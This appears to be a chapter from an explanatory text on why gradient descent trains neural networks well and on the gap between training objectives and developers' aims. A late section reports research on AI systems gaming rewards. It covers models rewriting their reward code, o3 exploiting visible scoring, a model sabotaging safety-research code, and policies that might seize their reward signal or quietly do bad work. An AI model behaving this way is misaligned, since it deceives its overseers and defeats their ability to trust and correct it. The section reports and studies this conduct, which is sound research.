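Unless P = NP, the hardness theorems rule out a fast method that finds the best weights for every training set. Yet gradient descent routinely brings the training loss of large image classifiers close to zero. Part of the explanation is that a large network has many exact fits, and training has to reach only one of them. This doesn't explain why the descent is stable even though developers use larger steps than textbook theory allows.

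### Many exact fits

For a network with one output, fitting n examples exactly means solving the n equations f(w; xᵢ) = yᵢ for the weights w. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, call a network over-parameterised if it has more weights than equations. The exact fits of such a network with m weights typically form a curved surface of dimension m − n.

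A classifier with ten outputs has ten equations per example, so the MNIST network with 100 hidden ReLUs has 600,000 equations but only 79,510 weights and biases. By this count, it isn't over-parameterised and would need at least 755 hidden neurons to be so.

For the two-weight network used earlier to derive backpropagation, this surface is the curve w₁w₂ = 5. The points (2, 2.5) and (2.5, 2) both have zero loss, but the point halfway between them gives an output of 5.0625 and a positive loss. The loss is also positive halfway between any other two points on the curve, however close they are, so it isn't convex even in a small neighbourhood of an exact fit. Liu and colleagues show that this is typical of over-parameterised networks. Networks with fewer weights than equations usually have isolated minima, and the loss is convex in a small neighbourhood of each.

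### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality

Gradient descent can converge quickly without convexity if the loss L satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality for some μ > 0:

½‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ μ(L(w) − L*),

where L* is the lowest possible loss. The gradient can then be zero only at a global minimum, and it must be steep wherever the loss is high. The inequality allows any number of global minima.

Suppose the curvature of the loss is at most β in every direction. A gradient step of size η then changes the loss by at most

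−η‖∇L‖² + ½βη²‖∇L‖².

The first term is the decrease that the slope predicts, and the second is the most that curvature can take back. If η ≤ 1/β, the second term cancels at most half of the first, so the loss falls by at least ½η‖∇L‖². By the PL inequality, this is at least ημ(L − L*), which gives

L(wₜ₊₁) − L* ≤ (1 − ημ)(L(wₜ) − L*).

The excess loss therefore falls geometrically. With ημ = 0.05, at most 0.6% of it remains after 100 steps.

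For the two-weight network, ½‖∇L‖² equals (w₁² + w₂²)L, so the inequality holds with μ equal to the smallest value of w₁² + w₂² in the region. When gradient descent starts at (2, 3) with η = 0.05, the output stays above 5, so w₁² + w₂² stays above 10 and every step at least halves the loss. The first step reduces it from 0.5 to 0.067. But the inequality fails if w₁ is negative, because the ReLU then outputs zero, which makes the gradient zero and leaves the loss at 12.5.

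With n examples, the tangent kernel takes the place of w₁² + w₂². It is an n × n matrix whose entry for examples i and j is ∇f(w; xᵢ)·∇f(w; xⱼ). Liu and colleagues prove that squared error satisfies the PL inequality with μ equal to the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. This eigenvalue is always zero if there are fewer weights than examples. If there are more weights than examples, Liu and colleagues argue by counting dimensions that it should be positive over most of the weight space.

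### How wide is wide enough?

Between 2018 and 2020, several groups proved that gradient descent reaches zero training loss in very wide networks. The proof by Liu and colleagues starts from random weights, where the tangent kernel's smallest eigenvalue λ₀ is positive unless the data are degenerate. Moving the weights a fixed distance changes the kernel by an amount that shrinks as one over the square root of the width. The PL inequality limits how far gradient descent has to travel, so in a wide enough network the eigenvalue stays positive along the whole path.

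The theorem covers squared error and smooth activation functions, although Liu and colleagues expect it to hold for ReLUs too. For one hidden layer, the required width is proportional to

nR⁸/(λ₀ − μ)²,

where R is the distance that training may need to cover and μ is the PL constant to be guaranteed. R is proportional to the length of the vector of initial errors, which grows as √n, so the required width grows at least as n⁵. For 60,000 examples, n⁵ is about 8 × 10²³, before any constants. The language-model layers mentioned in connection with quantisation have at most 14,336 inputs. The width is only a sufficient condition, so narrower networks may also satisfy the inequality, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

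*A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that most earlier proofs of geometric convergence assumed infinitely small steps, an infinitely wide network, special starting weights or a particular loss function.

Unlike ordinary networks, such wide networks also behave almost like linear functions of their weights during training, because each weight barely moves. Akiyama (2025), in *Block Coordinate Descent for Neural Networks Provably Finds Global Minima*, points out that deep learning often outperforms models of this kind, so the theory covers only part of what training achieves.

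The largest models have a huge number of weights, but also so many training examples that an exact fit may not exist. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a weaker condition, which requires the PL inequality only while the loss is above some level ε. Under this condition, gradient descent still reduces the loss to ε at the same geometric rate. Liu and colleagues describe the condition as plausible for large models, but don't prove that any particular model satisfies it.

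### Proofs for narrower networks

More recent work derives the PL inequality in more realistic settings, but only locally. *A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* does so for linear networks with two layers of weights and no activation function. *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) covers nonlinear networks of finite width whose tangent kernel meets a certain condition. Other papers assume the inequality instead. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026), for example, assumes a layer-by-layer version to prove convergence rates for a newer optimiser.

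Akiyama proves convergence to a global minimum for networks of any depth, without requiring extreme width, but for a different algorithm. Block coordinate descent is an established optimisation method that changes one group of variables at a time. As in the mixed-integer program, the hidden activations become variables. Let vⱼᵢ be the activations of layer j on example i, with v₀ᵢ = xᵢ. For a network with L layers of weights and one output, the method minimises

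Σᵢ [(W_L v_{L−1,i} − yᵢ)² + γ Σⱼ ‖s(Wⱼv_{j−1,i}) − vⱼᵢ‖²],

where the sum over j covers the hidden layers. The second part, weighted by γ, penalises activations that differ from what the network would compute. Each round works backwards from the output:

1. Adjust the output weights and the last hidden activations to bring the outputs closer to the labels.
2. For each earlier layer, adjust its weights slightly, then adjust its input activations until the layer reproduces the activations above it.
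3. At the first layer, where the inputs are fixed data, adjust only the weights.

The proof requires an activation function whose slope never falls below some positive number, so that each layer can be inverted in step 2. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, meets this condition. The training inputs must also be linearly independent, so that step 3 has an exact solution. There can therefore be no more examples than input dimensions, which means at most 784 images for MNIST. A linear function can already fit any labels exactly on such data, so the theorem covers only datasets that don't require a deep network to reach zero training loss.

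Ordinary ReLUs require skip connections and an extra step that sets negative activations to zero. Akiyama tested this version on 500 artificial examples with 600 inputs each. The training loss fell steadily with skip connections, but training failed to converge without them. The theorem shows that a simple local method can reach global minima, but it doesn't explain why ordinary backpropagation finds them.

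### Bad local minima

Bad local minima do exist in neural networks. Safran and Shamir's 2018 paper, which Akiyama cites, is titled *Spurious Local Minima Are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, where "spurious" means not global.

Larger networks have fewer obstacles to gradient descent. Liu and colleagues summarise two earlier results for sufficiently over-parameterised networks. Under mild assumptions, these networks have no strict local minima (points lower than all those around them). A path also leads from any local minimum to a global one without the loss ever rising. Neither result guarantees that gradient descent finds this path, and flat regions can remain, such as those where every ReLU is off.

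The one-weight network trained on (1, 1), (2, 0) and (−1, 1) shows how extra neurons can help even when bad minima remain. From a small positive starting weight, gradient descent stops at a loss of 1.8. Suppose we instead sum the outputs of ten such neurons with small random starting weights. The neurons that start positive fit the first two examples as closely as possible, the ones that start negative fit the third, and the loss reaches its minimum of 0.8. Training gets stuck at a higher loss only if all ten weights start with the same sign, which has a probability of about 0.2%.

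### Steps that are too large for the curvature

The geometric decrease derived above requires a step size of at most 1/β. Steps up to twice that size still lower the loss, but beyond 2/β even a simple quadratic can diverge. For the loss ½Sx², where S is the curvature, gradient descent gives

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηS)xₜ.

With η = 0.1 and S = 15, the error changes sign and halves at each step. With S = 30, it changes sign and doubles, so x goes from 1 to −2, then 4, then −8. The threshold between shrinking and growing is S = 2/η, which is 20 here.

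For a network, the corresponding quantity is the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. In 2021, Cohen and others found that the sharpness doesn't stay below 2/η throughout successful training. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows a typical run, which trained a Vision Transformer (an image model based on attention) on part of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images. Each step used the whole training set, and η was 0.01, so the threshold 2/η was 200.

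The sharpness rose to 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights then oscillated more and more widely along the sharpest direction, and the loss rose. The weights moved to a region where the sharpness was below 200, and the oscillation died down instead of diverging. The sharpness then rose again and the cycle repeated, while the loss fell over the long run. This regime is called the edge of stability. Why the sharpness rises is still unexplained.

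The two-weight network can recover in the same way. If it starts at (1.1, 4.6) with η = 0.1, the output is 5.06, very close to the target, but the sharpness is about 22 and the threshold is 20. The error changes sign at every step, and its size grows from 0.06 to almost 2 after 19 steps, which raises the loss about a thousandfold. The error then shrinks, and the weights settle at about (1.25, 4.01), where the fit is exact and the sharpness is 17.7.

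### Why oscillation lowers the sharpness

The textbook analysis uses a second-order expansion of the loss, which treats the curvature as constant. The explanation for the recovery, which Cohen and colleagues credit to a 2023 paper by Damian and others, needs the third order. Suppose the weights are at a distance x from a central point w̄ along the sharpest direction u. The gradient there is approximately

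∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xS(w̄)u + ½x²∇S(w̄).

The second term changes sign with x and causes the oscillation. The third term contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the centre. Each gradient descent step therefore includes a small component that lowers the sharpness. Larger oscillations strengthen this effect until the sharpness drops below the threshold and the oscillations shrink.

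In the two-weight network, we can calculate the effect exactly. If the output's error is r, one step multiplies w₂² − w₁² by 1 − η²r², whatever the sign of r. At an exact fit, the sharpness is w₁² + w₂², which is lowest when the weights are equal. Every swing reduces the difference between their squares and so moves the network towards flatter fits.

### Central flows

The individual swings are hard to predict, especially when several directions oscillate at once. Cohen and colleagues describe the average path instead. Over a few steps, the average of x is zero, but x² has a positive average σ². The averaged weights then follow what they call a central flow:

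dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)].

To find σ², they use the observation that the sharpness stays near 2/η. Descending the loss changes the sharpness at the rate −η∇S·∇L, and the oscillation lowers it at the rate ½ησ²‖∇S‖². When descent pushes the sharpness up against the threshold, these two effects cancel if

σ² = −2(∇S·∇L)/‖∇S‖².

If the sharpness is below the threshold, or descent alone would lower it, σ² is zero and the weights simply follow the gradient.

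The flow is equivalent to descending L(w) subject to S(w) ≤ 2/η. At the boundary, it removes the part of the motion that would violate this constraint. The loss along this averaged path never increases. The actual loss is higher by about σ²/η, because the weights bounce from side to side across a valley while their average moves along its floor.

Cohen and colleagues tested the flow on six architectures: a convolutional network, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 images, and an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba model on a sorting task. It generally predicted the path of the weights, the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve accurately. They also derived and tested a flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum (the running average of the gradient).

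The derivation is informal, so the evidence for it comes from these experiments. The predictions were less accurate with large steps, cross-entropy loss and ReLUs. The calculations also need a lot of computation, which limited the tests to small networks and datasets. Most importantly, the theory covers only training that uses the full dataset at every step. Cohen and colleagues cite evidence that SGD reduces curvature even more strongly, but it isn't clear that a single smooth path describes its average behaviour.

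*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) extends central flows to Adam, AdamW and gradient descent with momentum. It also shows that the variance of the oscillation acts as a Lagrange multiplier for the sharpness limit. The variance and sharpness satisfy conditions of the same form as the KKT conditions: the variance is never negative, the sharpness stays within its limit, and only directions with no slack oscillate. These conditions hold throughout training, not just at the end.

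Regis and Chewi tested the flows on three networks with up to about 157,000 weights, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and squared error. For gradient descent, the central flow stayed more than ten times closer to the actual weights than a model that ignores oscillation. In a longer run, the flow's error grew about tenfold when a second direction reached the threshold, but stayed far below the simpler model's. For Adam with standard settings, the flow was also more accurate than the simpler model, though by a smaller margin on two of the three networks. They cite a 2026 derivation by Berthier that separates the fast oscillation from the slow drift, but they have no proof that the flows stay close to the actual weights. Their analysis covers only full-dataset training.

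### Step size and the choice of solution

In a convex program with a unique optimum, every step size that makes gradient descent converge leads to the same point, so the choice affects only the speed. At the edge of stability, the step size η also determines which weights training can reach. A larger η makes progress faster but lowers the limit 2/η on the sharpness. Like weight decay in AdamW, the step size adds a constraint that doesn't appear in the loss.

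In the two-weight network, gradient descent from (1.1, 4.6) leads to about (1.09, 4.60) with a step size of 0.02, but to (1.25, 4.01) with a step size of 0.1. These two solutions compute the same function, but in larger networks different exact fits can give different predictions on new inputs. If the step size η is above 0.2, gradient descent can't settle stably at any exact fit, because none has a sharpness below 10.

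## Is the lowest training loss what the developer wants?

The previous sections judged training by how low the loss gets, but the loss is a formula that stands in for what a developer wants, such as a classifier that labels new images correctly or an assistant that gives useful answers.

Even a standard loss can rank networks in the wrong order. Suppose two classifiers each choose between two classes on ten examples. The first always gives the correct class a probability of 0.51, so it makes no mistakes, and its average cross-entropy is 0.67. The second gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 nine times and 0.01 once. It makes one mistake, but its average cross-entropy is lower, at 0.47.

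### A model's optimum and the real problem

Operations researchers met this difficulty long before deep learning. Ackoff and Sasieni (1968), in *Fundamentals of Operations Research*, explain that optimisation finds the best solution to the modelled problem. No model describes a problem exactly, so its optimum is never the best solution to the real problem, although a good model should lead to a good decision. They therefore advise analysts to compare the solution's predicted results with those of the procedure it would replace.

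By the late 1970s, Ackoff had become much more critical. *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (Ackoff, 1979) argued that the field's concept and practice of optimisation were among the reasons its methods were increasingly unsuited to its problems. According to *The futures of OR* (Pidd, 2001), Ackoff accused practitioners of choosing and distorting problems so that their favourite techniques would apply. Pidd agreed that messy strategic problems needed other approaches, but thought Ackoff had underrated mathematics. He cited the large optimisation models that firms use for dynamic pricing.

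Machine learning developers also adapt problems to their techniques, for example when they minimise cross-entropy instead of the number of mistakes. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) points out that every formulation of an optimisation problem leaves out information. This makes the problem manageable, but the missing information may be important.

### The optimizer's curse

An option chosen by optimising an imperfect estimate also tends to look better than it is. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that this happens even if every estimate is right on average.

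An analyst chooses among three options that are all worth exactly zero, estimating each one with an independent error from the standard normal distribution and picking the highest estimate. The three absolute differences between pairs of estimates add up to twice the distance from the lowest estimate to the highest. Each difference averages 2/√π, or 1.13, so that distance averages 1.69. By symmetry, the highest estimate averages half of this, so the analyst overestimates the value of the chosen option by 0.85 on average.

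If one option really is better, the overestimate is smaller. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) gives these figures for three options whose true values are equally spaced.

| Distance between neighbouring true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
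| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper understated the problem because of a simulation error. For a distance of 1, it gave an overestimate of 0.22 instead of 0.54.

Smith and Winkler correct each estimate by combining it with prior knowledge about how good such options usually are. Suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution. The best guess for an option is then its estimate divided by 1 + s², where s is the standard deviation of the estimation error. An estimate of 2 with s = 1 becomes 1, and an estimate of 3 with s = 3 becomes 0.3, so the correction reverses the order of the two options. How well it works depends on the quality of the prior knowledge.

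Training has the same bias, because it chooses the weights that look best on a sample. For any fixed weights w, the lowest empirical risk is at most Rₙ(w). Averaging over all possible samples gives

E[min Rₙ(w)] ≤ min R(w),

where R is the expected risk. For example, take the loss ½(w − x)² and three numbers x from a distribution with variance 1. The lowest possible expected risk is 0.5. The sample mean has an average training loss of 0.33 but an average expected risk of 0.67. An optimality gap of zero on the training data would leave this difference unchanged.

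### Over-optimised reward models

Language model developers often optimise a score produced by another trained network. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a winner's curse in this method, meaning that the reward model tends to overrate the answer it scores highest.

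Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and both standard normal. The highest of n standard normal draws averages at most √(2 log n), a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse best-of-n sampling. For n = 1,000 the actual average is about 3.2. The highest-scoring answer would then have an average score of 4.6, twice its average true quality of 2.3, but drawing more samples would still raise the average true quality.

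With real reward models, quality can also fall. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a controlled study by Gao and colleagues (2023) that used a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. As training moved the language model further from its starting point, the score it was optimising kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute this to a shift in the language model's answers, which come to differ from those the reward model was trained on, so the reward model scores them less accurately.

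*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows when more sampling becomes harmful for problems with right and wrong answers. The outcome depends on whether correct or incorrect answers are more common among the highest scores. Suppose half of all answers are correct. Their scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while the scores of incorrect answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. An answer that scores 2 then has a 67% chance of being correct, but one that scores 5 has only a 1.5% chance. The best of 200 answers typically scores about 5, so it is almost always wrong, even though the reward model rates correct answers higher on average.

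Preference data also limit how much optimisation can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measure the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler divergence K, the average logarithm of how many times more likely the tuned model is than the original to give its answers. They assume that the true quality of the answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that M comparisons can improve the average quality by at most

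σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit, K, applies because a model that stays close to the original can't pick out very rare answers. The second applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and about 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt. The developer has no information about any others.

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the data limit the gain to 3.58σ. Doubling the number of comparisons would raise this limit by only 5%. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the preferences. The stand-in was a smaller reward model, as is usual for developers, with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. A curve of the predicted form explained 97–99% of the variation in the results. The theorem limits how high quality can go but doesn't predict the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Because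 the gold standard was also a model, the experiments can't detect mistakes that it shares with the smaller ones.

Wang and colleagues apply robust optimisation, an operations research method for making decisions with uncertain data, to the problem. The standard version assumes the reward model's error is limited and chooses the answers with the highest reward in the worst case. Their version minimises worst-case regret, where regret is how much better the developer could have done knowing the true rewards.

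Suppose two answers have scores of 1.0 and 0.8, and the errors in the two scores add up to at most 0.5. Standard robust optimisation gives each answer half the time, regardless of which scored higher. Minimising regret gives the first answer 70% of the time. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the regret method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43. GRPO and PPO, two common training methods that don't allow for errors in the scores, reached 1.27 and 1.20. Standard robust optimisation was too cautious and reached only 0.79.

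### Networks with the same training loss

The optimizer's curse comes from errors in the objective. But two networks that fit the training data equally well can also behave differently on new data. Shengchao Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas demonstrated this in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2020). They trained image classifiers on random labels, then continued from those weights with the correct labels. SGD again fitted every training image, but test accuracy was up to 40% lower than when training started from random weights.

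This happened only without explicit regularisation, meaning measures that discourage complicated fits. With measures such as weight decay and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images), the bad start didn't affect test accuracy. The experiment shows that some perfect fits to the training data do poorly on test data, and that SGD doesn't always avoid them. Developers don't start from weights fitted to random labels, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training is likely to find such fits.

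In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang and colleagues' simplest method was to draw random weights until a network classified all the training images correctly. On small datasets, these networks did about as well on test images as networks trained by SGD. Networks that generalise well therefore seem to be common among those that fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent may not be needed to explain why training finds them.

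The method is practical only with very few examples. If every labelling of two-class data were equally likely, fitting 16 images would take about 65,000 guesses on average, and fitting 32 would take 4.3 billion. Peleg and Hein (2024) compared random and SGD-trained networks of different sizes, also with few examples. Wider networks generalised better when trained by SGD but not when fitted at random, so SGD does contribute to generalisation. Deeper networks did worse under both methods. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved that a random perfect fit usually generalises well if a much narrower network could have produced the labels. Gradient descent's tendency towards large margins is thus only one of several influences on which fit a developer gets.

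D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use the term underspecification for cases where many models do equally well on the available tests but differ in use. Their first example is a standard epidemic model in which each infectious person initially infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days on average. Cases at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can determine this difference but not β and D separately. The early growth rate is 0.1 both when β = 0.2 and D = 10 and when β = 0.6 and D = 2, but the share of the population infectious at the peak is 15% in the first case and 1.5% in the second.

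They found the same problem in 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images, but more than 2 points on pixelated images. In a similar study, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on the standard test, but from 0% to 66.2% on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

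Miller and colleagues (2021) reported more reassuring results in *Accuracy on the Line*. Across many models and several changes in the data, accuracy on familiar data predicted accuracy on new kinds of data well, though there were exceptions, including some artificial image distortions. The findings are compatible. A model with 90% accuracy will usually beat one with 70% in new conditions too, but this is little help in ranking 100 models that are all within about a point of each other. A developer needs another test or an explicit requirement to choose among those.

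### Stopping before the minimum

Developers often don't try to reach the lowest training loss. In early stopping, they measure the loss on a separate validation set at regular intervals and save the weights each time. When this loss hasn't improved for a set number of measurements, they stop training and keep the weights that gave the lowest validation loss.

A small example shows why this can help. Suppose the best weights for new data are (1, 0), but noise in the training set moves the training minimum to (1, 5). The curvature of the loss is 1 for the first weight and only 0.01 for the second, so the data determine the second weight poorly. Gradient descent starts at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.5. Each step halves the first weight's error but moves the second weight only 0.5% of the remaining distance to 5.

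| Steps | Weights | Expected risk above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.5 |
| 7 | (0.99, 0.17) | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | (1.00, 4.97) | 0.12 |

It is best to stop after seven steps, although the gradient isn't zero there and the training loss would continue to fall. The benefit of stopping early depends on noise affecting mainly the slow directions. If (1, 5) were also best for new data, stopping early would only do harm.

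Relying on validation loss can also lead developers to stop training too soon. Power and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on arithmetic problems and found that training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy took close to a million steps to catch up. This delayed improvement is called grokking. The optimizer's curse applies to validation too. The lowest of many noisy measurements is too low on average, so developers need the untouched test set for the final estimate.

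### The objective of training and the aims of the trained system

Even with a better optimiser, the developer would still have to choose what to optimise. In *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines a box called Opt that can take any program for scoring strings of n bits and find the highest-scoring string, using only n times the computation needed for one score. A developer could use Opt once to find a program that predicts sensor data, including a reward signal, and again to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns a high reward. Christiano warns that over a long period this policy might acquire influence in order to secure its reward. In the comments, Rohin Shah adds that the policy would most obviously try to seize control of the reward signal.

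Another commenter, Ofer, objected that a program returned by Opt might itself be an optimiser with a different objective. Christiano suggested using Opt again to search for inputs on which the program behaves badly. Ofer doubted that anyone could write a reliable test for bad behaviour, especially if the program behaved well whenever a test could catch it.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had introduced terms for this second problem. The base objective is the criterion that training uses to select a network. A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on some objective represented inside it. That internal objective is called its mesa-objective, or learned objective. The base objective and the mesa-objective can agree on all the training data and differ elsewhere.

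In an experiment by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), agents learned a video game in which the reward was a coin at the far end of each level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still tended to run to the end and often ignored the coin, because both goals had earned the same reward in training. This is another case of underspecification, but here the agent competently pursues the wrong goal instead of just making more errors. We can't tell from this behaviour alone whether the agent searches for plans internally, as a mesa-optimiser does by definition.

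Hubinger and colleagues require an internal objective because otherwise every system would count as an optimiser. For any network, someone can invent a function that equals 1 for that network and 0 for all others, and the network maximises it. But the requirement may be too narrow. Repeating the update

y ← y(1.5 − xy²/2)

from a suitable start brings y ever closer to 1/√x. For x = 4, it takes y from 0.6 to 0.468 and then to 0.497, on its way to 0.5. This is an optimisation method, but the objective doesn't appear anywhere in the update.

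Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued against assuming that a system trained by reinforcement learning will seek reward. A basic training step is

w ← w + αR∇log π(a; w),

where a is the action taken, π(a; w) is its probability and R is the reward. The reward determines how strongly the step reinforces the action, but the network doesn't need to represent or value it. Suppose honest work earns 1 and tampering with the reward earns 100, but the initial policy tampers with a probability of one in a billion. In a million attempts, there is only a 0.1% chance that it will ever tamper, so training will almost certainly reinforce honest work. Opt would choose tampering, because tampering is the global optimum.

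Turner later clarified that the argument concerns methods that adjust a policy directly, as in this formula. A system that chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward does seek reward. Ajeya Cotra (2022) raised another concern, that training may favour systems that do whatever scores best, including deceiving their human evaluators, over systems that try to do what the developers intended.

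Tampering may also be more common than in the example, because language models are trained on text about tests and scoring. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating. The model then rewrote its own reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials of a task on which it had never trained. That is only 0.14% of trials, but often enough for further training to reinforce the behaviour.

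Newer models exploit visible scoring rules much more often. The evaluation group METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks, where it could usually see how the scoring worked, and in 8 of 1,087 runs on another set. This is consistent with a learned tendency to pursue high scores, but also with Turner's account, in which training reinforced particular tricks that the model then reused.

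MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in unrelated tests, and it sabotaged code for safety research in 12% of runs. When the training prompts said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The reward was the same in both cases, so it can't by itself have determined what the model learned. This supports Turner's point that reward reinforces behaviour in a context, but it leaves open whether a more capable system would come to seek reward itself.

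An unintended tendency may also be hard to detect from the score. Suppose a model has learned to avoid certain tasks. It can refuse them openly or do them badly without saying so. A score that counts only completed items gives hidden bad work at least as many points as an open refusal, so a developer who prefers the refusal has to require honesty separately.

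## Should a requirement on a model be a penalty or a constraint?

A developer who needs a model to be honest as well as capable, or small enough to run on a phone, can build the requirement into training in two ways. A fixed penalty adds the requirement to the loss with a weight chosen in advance:

minimise f(x) + c·g(x).

Here x stands for the model's weights, f is the loss, g measures the quantity that the developer wants to limit, and c is the penalty weight. A constraint states the limit ε instead:

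minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ ε.

Fixed penalties are common because any ordinary training program can minimise a single loss. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that fixed penalties are often the wrong choice for a non-negotiable requirement, because the right penalty weight may not exist, finding it takes a lot of computation if it does, and the weight doesn't show how strict the requirement is.

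### A problem that no penalty weight solves

In a convex problem, a fixed penalty can give the right answer. In the earlier example with the loss (w − 5)²/2 and the limit w ≤ 2, the shadow price was 3, and minimising (w − 5)²/2 + 3w gives w = 2. But developers rarely know the shadow price in advance, and it changes with the loss. If the loss is ten times as large, the same weight of 3 gives w = 4.7.

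In a nonconvex problem, there may be no penalty weight whose minimiser solves the constrained problem. Ramirez and colleagues adapt an example by Degrave and Korshunova in which we minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the solution is the largest x allowed, arcsin ε. For ε = 0.6 this is about 0.644, where cos x = 0.8.

The penalised objective is cos x + c sin x. It curves downwards over the whole interval, so its minimum must be at one of the ends. It equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2, which leaves three cases:

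- If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2. There sin x = 1, so the solution ignores the limit.
- If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0. There sin x = 0, far below the limit, but cos x has its worst value, 1.
- If c is exactly 1, both ends are minima.

Using the correct shadow price as the weight doesn't help. For ε = 0.6 the shadow price is 0.75, and with that weight the penalised objective reaches its maximum at arcsin 0.6.

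A graph of sin x against cos x shows why. The trade-offs form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. Minimising a weighted sum means moving a straight line towards the origin until it last touches the curve, which happens at an end. The same happens in any problem whose trade-off curve bulges outwards at the required limit. A developer can't check for this without first solving the constrained problem.

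The problem is the weighted sum itself, since a fixed weight works here when only the violation is penalised. The penalty c·max(0, sin x − 0.6) puts the minimum at arcsin 0.6 for every c above 2. Ramirez and colleagues exclude classical penalty methods of this kind from their criticism.

### Adjusting the multiplier during training

Instead of choosing the weight, a developer can let training find it. The Lagrangian of the constrained problem is f(x) + λ(g(x) − ε), and gradient descent-ascent alternates between two updates:

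λ ← max(0, λ + η(g(x) − ε)),

x ← x − α(∇f(x) + λ∇g(x)).

The first update raises the multiplier λ when the model exceeds the limit and lowers it when the model is below the limit. The second is an ordinary training step with λ as the penalty weight. The dual step size η sets how fast λ changes, and the method is a fixed penalty when η = 0.

The multiplier can overshoot, because it adds up all past violations. The table shows this for the loss (w − 5)²/2 with the limit w ≤ 2, starting from w = 5 and λ = 0, with α = 0.5 and η = 1. The last two columns include a damping term.

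| Step | λ, plain | w, plain | λ, damped | w, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 3 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.25 | 3 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 3 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.63 | 3 | 2.09 |
| 6 | 2.63 | 2 | 3 | 2.05 |
| 7 | 2.63 | 2.19 | 3 | 2.02 |

In the plain version, w reaches the limit at step 2, but by then the multiplier is 4.5 instead of 3, so w keeps falling. The multiplier then drops too far and w exceeds the limit again. These swings eventually die out here, but in larger problems they can continue. In a fairness experiment in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024), the model broke at least one of several constraints in 85% of the iterations shown, all of which came after its accuracy had settled. A developer who stopped training at an arbitrary point would probably have had a model that failed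 a requirement.

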